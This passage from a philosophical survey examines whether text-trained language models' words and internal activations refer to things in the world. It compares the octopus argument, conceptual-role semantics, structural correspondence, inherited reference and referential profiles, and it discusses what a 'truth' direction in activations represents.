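A defender of the constitution view denies step 2, holding that no one could have identified the forms in a text without relying on meaning, since differences in meaning helped determine which differences between marks count. But this denial does not show that the octopus could learn meaning. The octopus can tell apart the dots and dashes that the cable delivers, and it can learn where words begin and end without knowing what a coconut is. The defender must add that the contrasts and uses visible in text include enough of those that fix meaning. Bender and Koller would disagree, because although they accept the slogan that meaning is use, they take "use" to be what people do with language in the world, not the distribution of words in a corpus.

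One response is to give up reference altogether. Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, follows Saussure and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida in treating meaning as a position in a system of differences, which needs no objects outside the system. Vromen wants such a theory partly because language models work entirely within text. That is a reason to use the theory to describe language models, but not to think it is true of meaning. If the word "Paris" has only a position in the system, a model's state cannot be about the city in the sense in dispute.

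Researchers have long disagreed about the conclusion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject step 1. They point out that "justice" has no obvious referent, and that people can reason about a king of San Francisco although there isn't one. Even for "postage stamp", the objects seem to matter less than one might think. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that it will be delivered.

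They conclude that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and uses in which an expression or internal state takes part. For example, the equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. A symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. Researchers therefore have to study how a model's states relate to one another to find out what they mean, because the training data and architecture don't settle the question. Text can help a model learn conceptual roles because human concepts produced the text, much as the moon's movements can help someone work out a theory of gravity.

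Their examples show that an individual word can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could. People can reason about a king of San Francisco partly because "San Francisco" refers to a city, while the octopus has no word with a referent to start from.

On this account, an internal state is about Paris because of its relations to the states for France, the Seine, capital cities and so on. But as the permutation argument showed, something else can occupy the same position in a copy of the structure. In Putnam's less artificial example, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences using the word "water", but they refer to different liquids.

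Piantadosi and Hill keep reference as an optional part of a conceptual role, important for some concepts and not others. A role that includes a link to Paris can distinguish Paris from its counterparts, but the octopus argument is a challenge to the claim that a text-trained model has such a link. Their reply is therefore incomplete for "Paris", though it works well for "and".

### Matching structures

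Perhaps the relations inside a model match those in the world closely enough to connect the two. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three text-trained models' activations for colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Along certain directions, the activations for an event fell between those for earlier and later events.

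Such a match can leave undecided what the words refer to, as the points of the compass illustrate. Suppose a language describes "north", "east", "south" and "west" only by which directions are opposite and which is a quarter turn clockwise from which. If every word refers instead to the next direction clockwise, all these descriptions remain true. Real texts also include the fact that the sun rises in the east, which removes the ambiguity within the language but leaves open what "sun" refers to. If someone points in one direction and says "north", the other three directions follow. So a model that has learned the structure from text may need very few links to the world. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a few grounded examples were enough for models to align their structure with the real one. This is good evidence that the models had the right relations,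 but it is not evidence that their states referred to anything before they saw the examples.

The philosopher Iwan Williams (who is not the Williams who criticised Lewis's account of naturalness) asks what else is needed. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a paper for the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that a match counts only if the system exploits it. This involves two requirements:

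- Later processing must respond to the internal relations. If the colours of someone's neurons happened to match something in their surroundings, the colours would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.
- The system's success must depend on how good the match is. The distances between activations in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog.

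Some evidence suggests that models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models name a capital by adding a particular vector to an activation. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tended to turn "China" into "Beijing", although adding it had no effect in 37% of cases. But a model can contain a match without using it. In the experiment by Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did not use its circle of months to add months.

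The second requirement is harder to test, because the way people write about colours also reflects how colours are related. A model might use a match with word statistics and match the colours as a side effect. In 2023 Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the cities' true coordinates, as estimated by a probe. Pushing them away made two models considerably worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. However, the experiment did not compare these effects with those of disrupting a match with word statistics.

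Williams proposes a comparison that could distinguish between the two explanations. "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the actual capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

To do this, they would have to decide what counts as good performance. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people will write. Williams looks to training to determine the model's task, as one might look to evolution to find out what a frog's tongue is for. A frog snaps at small black things because its ancestors survived by eating flies,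 so catching a black pellet is a failure. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it assigns a high probability to what people write. If a model is also trained on people's ratings of how honest its answers are, its task can include telling the truth.

On this account, an internal state is about Paris if its relations to other states match Paris's relations to other places and this match explains the model's success. A set of dots on paper might match equally well, but it fails the second condition because the model's training had nothing to do with the dots. The second condition therefore avoids Newman's objection to claims that mention only structure. Part of the link to Paris also comes from outside the model, from the people who wrote the text or rated the answers, because their words were about Paris.

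### Inheriting reference

Words alone might be enough to refer to things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trails don't refer to anyone. They also imagine a student called Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. His only source is a short article that wrongly credits the mathematician Giuseppe Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about him is false. Yet Luke has still referred to Peano, so he has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel.

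The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they rely on other speakers who can. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the octopus argument leaves out this history. A model's training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and that history exists whether or not the model has access to it.

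In this reply, Mandelkern and Linzen slightly change Bender and Koller's question, from whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and things to whether its words *stand* in that relation. Luke's message is about Peano even though Luke could not pick him out of a crowd. So the octopus could send a message about coconuts even if it could not recognise one.

It is less clear whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. One might require a speaker to intend, at least implicitly, to use a name as others do. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models can inherit the reference of names and many general terms even if they have no mental states. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative based on J. L. Austin's work on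 speech acts. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can be true or false.

Inheritance gives the clearest answer to the problem of matching positions. The word "Paris" refers to Paris rather than some counterpart because the history of the word's use began with Paris. But this answer covers only words, not activations. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, holds that external relations determine what "Paris" is about and that looking for the answer in a network's computations is a mistake. If the same is true of features, researchers could describe every connection in a network without finding out what its features represent.

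*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) extends the idea to internal states. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. For example, Paris affects what people write, their writing affects the training, and the training keeps the states that help. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on people's judgments can provide such a history, and that training on text alone may do so in limited domains. Williams sees a difficulty with the first requirement, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

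### Referential profiles

A causal history does not explain how a model keeps Paris in France separate from Paris in Texas. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can be inherited but thinks it involves more than a link between a word and an object. He proposes that people refer by means of *referential profiles*. The profile for Paris includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and ways of correcting mistakes, which all converge on the city. Speakers have different profiles, and they draw on only part of a profile on each occasion. They can still talk about the same city if their profiles overlap enough for them to correct one another.

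Models have no memories of Paris, but people's profiles leave traces in text. Rhee uses the standard mathematics of training to explain how a model could take these over. In simplified form, the score for a possible next token v is

$$z_v = \langle h, e_v\rangle + b_v$$

Here h is the final activation, e_v is a list of weights for token v, and b_v is a constant. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The scores determine a probability p(v) for each token. The slope of the training error with respect to each score is p(v) − 1 for the correct token and p(v) for every other token. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives the correct token, "France", a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The slopes are −0.4 and 0.1. Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for "France" rises and the score for "Texas" falls. Over many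 examples, the model learns to respond to "Paris" differently after a sentence about the Louvre than after one about Texas.

For Rhee, a state is about the French city if the context has activated the right profile and that profile comes from people's dealings with the city. The first condition distinguishes the two cities called Paris, because they have different positions in one structure. It cannot distinguish Paris from its counterpart in a copy of the whole structure, because the counterpart has a matching profile. Only the second condition can do that, and it is the same causal history that appears in the previous account. The proposal therefore explains how a model uses inherited reference better than it explains how reference could arise in a new way.

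Rhee also cites the Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence, because amplifying it changes what the model writes. This shows that the feature affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature refers to, since the model would write the same words whatever "Golden Gate Bridge" referred to.

### An activation that tracks truth

Suppose researchers mark a set of statements as true or false and find a direction in a model's activations along which the true ones score high and the false ones low. Reversing a statement's score also reverses whether the model classifies it as true or false. The researchers label the direction "true". But most true statements in such a set are also widely believed, so the label "widely believed" would fit the results just as well. The two labels differ in the story about Poland. After the capital's little-noticed move to Kraków, "Warsaw is the capital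 of Poland" is false but still widely believed, and it still scores high because the model has not changed. The accounts disagree about whether the model has made a mistake.

| Account | What the label "true" requires | The high score for "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | a link to something outside language, which text alone cannot teach | no error by the model; only the researchers' reading of it is wrong |
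| Piantadosi and Hill | the score plays the role of truth in the model's inferences | no error is visible if the scores are consistent |
| Williams | the model succeeds because its scores match the facts, not just what people write | an error if this condition holds |
| Rhee | the context activates the right profile, inherited from people's dealings with the world | the right profile, but out of date |

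The conceptual-role requirement is easy to test. A statement and its negation should get opposite scores, and "p and q" should score high only when p and q both do. A high score therefore cannot mean "false", because "and" would then have to mean "or". But an outdated encyclopedia can also be consistent, so consistency alone cannot distinguish truth from a coherent set of mistaken beliefs.

On Williams's account, a model can misrepresent a fact and still perform its task. A model trained only to predict text might do this task by first estimating what is true and then adjusting for what people are likely to write. It could then have the wrong internal score for "Warsaw" and still correctly predict that people will write "Warsaw". It might instead rely on word statistics throughout, in which case "true" would be the wrong label.

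Ratings for honesty do not clearly settle the matter, because raters can be wrong too. Those who had not heard about the move would approve of "Warsaw". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that training on text makes features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. On this account, the correct label is closer to "believed" than to "true", and the high score is no mistake. Williams can reply that raters favour true answers because those answers are true, at least when the raters know the facts. This reply is weakest where raters share a mistake, since training then rewards the mistake. The label "true" has better support where something other than opinion decides the reward, as when a computer runs a model's program and checks the output.

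More basically, if the words in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" inherit their reference to Warsaw and Poland, the sentence is true or false even when a model writes it, just as Luke's message was false. But a false sentence doesn't by itself make the score a mistake. For that, there must be a separate standard for the score.

A history of selection could supply a standard for error. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that if a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for another is an error. They also mention a weaker standard, which requires only that other people assess the system's uses as correct or incorrect. This makes error too easy to find, because researchers could make a direction misrepresent just by labeling it and holding it to that label. Yetman's four conditions allow the direction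 to represent truth, but they do not determine whether its high score for "Warsaw" is a mistake.

A defender of the interpretation view treats "true" and "widely believed" as rival labels for a direction that researchers have already identified. On the constitution view, the choice between them also affects what the feature is. The high score for "Warsaw" is a fault in how the feature works if the direction's use in the model makes it a feature for truth, but is normal if that use makes it a feature for common belief. Researchers would therefore have to study how the model uses the direction before they could tell which scores belong to the feature and which are errors.
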